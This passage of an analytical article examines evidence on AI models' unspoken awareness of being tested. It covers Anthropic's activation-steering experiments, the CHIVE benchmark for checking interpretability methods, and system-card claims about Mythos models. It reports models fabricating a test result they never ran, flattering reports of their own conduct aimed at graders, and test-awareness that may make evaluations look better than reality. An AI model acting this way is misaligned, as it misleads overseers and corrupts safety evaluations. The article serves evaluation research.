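For comparison, Anthropic weakened five directions with no relevant meaning, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. This affected misbehavior about as much as weakening the first direction did, or less, so some of the increase may have come from disturbing the model in any direction. Anthropic also acknowledges that a direction may represent more than awareness. For example, one may also affect how friendly the model is.

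Anthropic remained fairly confident that it could test the model for major problems because, besides these experiments, it had realistic data from internal use. Earlier models had also behaved in real use much as the tests had led it to expect.

### Checking the method where answers exist

Nobody can check an explanation of unspoken awareness, so Karvonen and colleagues propose first testing the method that produced it on similar questions whose answers can be checked. These questions ask why a given unusual behavior happened. The better a method does on them, the more trust it deserves on the questions that can't be checked.

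Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that CHIVE's checkable questions may be the wrong kind. CHIVE covers causes that a researcher can isolate by editing a prompt, while developers use interpretability tools to look for a model's hidden motives and suspicions. Karvonen and colleagues see some overlap, because many of CHIVE's causes depend on how the model represents its input internally, such as how it reads an ambiguous sentence.

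The overlap is probably better for some claims than for others. Like the planted behaviors that tools have helped to find, unspoken awareness of a test may never come up in the conversation, so the tools may detect it better than the CHIVE results suggest. But CHIVE tests questions like whether that awareness caused a particular action, and the tools didn't help with those.

Researchers could choose closer substitutes. For example, they could tell a model that some conversations are tests, as peralice did, and see whether a method predicts how its behavior changes. Some doubt would remain, because a suspicion the model forms on its own may affect it differently from a statement in the prompt.

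### How system cards present these explanations

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Its 2026 system cards contain many explanations based on reading activations, some better supported than others.

The June card contains one of the better-supported explanations. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 often represented a grader while working on certain coding tasks in training, and described this evidence as correlational. When Anthropic then weakened those representations, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or say it had followed instructions, and its training scores fell.

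In a second experiment, Anthropic edited the training prompts to look more like real use. The same habits became less common, but the model's measured awareness of graders fell only modestly. Anthropic concluded that this awareness contributes to the habits, as do other features of the prompts.

Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 provides less support for its explanations. A Claude-based investigator used a natural-language autoencoder to look for differences between what the model represented internally and what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early version of the model. Monitoring had flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, so the findings don't show how common each pattern is.

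In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its own test runs. The model had no way to run code, so the transcript alone proves that it invented the result. The further claim that the model knew it was inventing the result depends on the autoencoder, whose descriptions included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". This claim seems plausible, but such descriptions often contain false details, and the card reports no experiment to confirm it.

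The September card's hedging is inconsistent. In another example, it says the descriptions "suggested" that the model saw a conversation as a graded exercise, but its list of patterns states without qualification that the model "thinks the environment is fake". Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment problem.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores from the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model rated out of 10 how much each test transcript showed awareness of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the descriptions of the activations connect the awareness to a specific choice or action.

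That amounts to a causal claim, and reading activations is weak evidence for one. The CHIVE experiments showed this with other models and behaviors. cheema also objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. Without one, readers can't tell whether the tests made Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is, or by how much.
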